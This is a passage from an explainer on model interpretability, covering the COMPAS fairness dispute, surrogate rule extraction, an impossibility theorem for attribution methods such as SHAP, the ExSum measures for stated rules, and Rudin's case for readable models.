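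Unequal error rates don't prove that a score uses race either. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. The effect of race in the regression may therefore be misleading about how COMPAS works. The difference in error rates is real, but people still disagree about whether it is unfair.

Northpointe later said that its guide was an informal description and did not cover transformations of the inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, take this as a sign that the formula transforms age. They also write that they could find the flaw in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and code.

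*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) examines the same scores using a Rashomon set, here all the reasonable models of COMPAS. It takes two defendants whose scores differ in a way that seems to point to race and compares how these models explain the difference.

Extracted rules can contain the same error as ProPublica's regression. A tree with at most five splits per path has to divide every input into a few broad bands. If the black box's output varies smoothly with an input, the bands miss some of that variation, and the tree may then split on another input that correlates with what they missed. A reader who finds a suspicious input near the bottom of a tree could test it by refitting the surrogate with finer bands, or a smooth curve, for the inputs above it.

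### A limit on attribution scores

Attribution scores don't need bands, and some of them add up exactly to the model's output. Balagopalan and colleagues found no fidelity gaps for SHAP, a popular way of calculating Shapley values, when it used all the inputs. But scores can add up exactly and still not show what happens when an input changes.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, prove this for a broad class of methods. The theorem covers any method that is "complete" and "linear". Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output:

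$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, when the model adds up one function per input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

A feature's score for one customer doesn't show how the prediction would change if that feature changed. Suppose a model predicts from age alone whether a customer will return an order. It predicts 50% for a 40-year-old and 30% on average, so age gets a score of 20 points. Between ages 35 and 45, the prediction could stay flat, rise from 40% to 60%, or fall from 60% to 40%. The score is 20 points in all three cases because it is the difference between the prediction at 40 and the average prediction. If the average were 50%, the score would be zero, but the prediction could still be rising steeply at 40.

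The theorem generalises this. Imagine that a user looks at an input's score and decides whether the model has one kind of behaviour near this case or another, for example whether it ignores small changes in the input or responds to them. For any way of deciding,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the response when it exists, and specificity is the chance of finding none when it doesn't. Both figures are for the least favourable model. A coin toss achieves 50% on each, and no method of reading the scores can guarantee a better combination.

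The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary over a range around the case, and that some of the comparison cases lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the possible models are varied enough to behave in any way near the case and be piecewise linear elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Whatever the model does near the case, you can then adjust it far away to get any score.

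This result concerns the worst-case model, so scores might still work well for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten neural networks on each of several standard data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at identifying which inputs the output was sensitive to and whether raising an input would raise the output. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the slope at the case itself, could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

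Despite the theorem, most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and gradients are reliable for very small changes to the input. For larger changes, you can run the model with many different values of the input and record the outputs. This is slow with many inputs, but it measures the model's response directly. Occlusion, which did well at finding biased predictions about hate speech, is a simple version of this method.

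The theorem is also less relevant to page likes. Its proof is for inputs that vary continuously, and the researchers expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values, but a like has only two. You can find out how one like affects the model's prediction for one person by removing it and running the model again. The theorem is also about behaviour near a single case, so it doesn't show that averages over many people, or extracted rules, are no better than guessing.

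### Testing a rule that someone has stated

People who read many local explanations tend to form general rules, such as "the model treats 'not' as negative". *ExSum* (2022) proposes stating such a rule precisely and measuring how well it holds. The rule must specify which words it covers and the range in which their attribution scores should fall.

Coverage is the share of all words that the rule applies to. Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the stated range. Suppose a test set has 10,000 words. If the rule applies to 200 of them and 180 of those have scores in the range, coverage is 2% and validity is 90%. A single rule often has low coverage, so the aim is to find a collection of rules that together cover most of the text.

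A rule can have high validity simply because its range is very wide. The paper therefore uses a third measure, sharpness, which is one minus the chance that a randomly chosen score would fall in the range. In one example, a range from −0.01 to 1.0 has a validity of 90.4%, but a random score would fall in it 71.4% of the time. Its sharpness is therefore only 28.6%, and the rule is much less informative than its validity suggests.

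The same idea would work for rules about behavioural data. For the rule "more than 11% of likes in interior design means female", coverage would be the share of users who meet the condition, and validity would be the share of those users whom the model labels female. If the model labels 32% of all users female, the rule would be nearly useless at 35% validity and impressive at 90%. Checking each group separately would have revealed the problem with the surrogate that approved 60 minority applicants whom the model refused.

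For text, though, ExSum compares rules with attribution scores, not with the model's behaviour. If the scores describe the model badly, a rule can have perfect validity and still be wrong about the model.

### Why not use a readable model?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of the work on COMPAS, goes further and argues that an explanation that doesn't match the model perfectly is wrong about some cases. In her view, a model that people can read needs no surrogate, so nobody has to measure fidelity or guess which inputs the model uses.

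Rudin and colleagues argue that courts would lose nothing by using simple models, because they predict reoffending as well as complicated ones. Their example predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 19 or 20, is 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. They don't recommend using it, but anyone can see what it does and object. A judge who knows how much a score depends on age and criminal record can also adjust for something the score leaves out, such as a drug treatment programme.

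Simple models also make mistakes in the data easier to find. If 1% of the entries in the 137-item COMPAS questionnaire were wrong, about three quarters of defendants would have at least one error. The score for violent crime uses at most 26 of the items, but nearly a quarter of defendants would still have an error in those. Defendants have no way to check the calculation.

A readable model can still be flawed, as the asthma rule was. A developer also still has to choose between many rule sets that are about equally accurate. But the developer can pick the rules that treat groups most equally, and those rules will determine the decisions.

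The main reply is that models of behavioural data need more inputs. The model of defendants needs two or three, while a model of page likes tends to predict worse if it can use only a few of its thousands of pages. In the Flemish Facebook data, replacing the black box with rules based on groups of pages would add about 370 mistakes among 6,733 people. The loss of accuracy was smaller on Flickr.

Those comparisons probably exaggerate how much worse a readable model predicts, because the rules were trained on the black box's labels rather than the true ones. A GAM with one curve for each group of pages, trained on the true labels, would also be readable and might well make up part of the difference.
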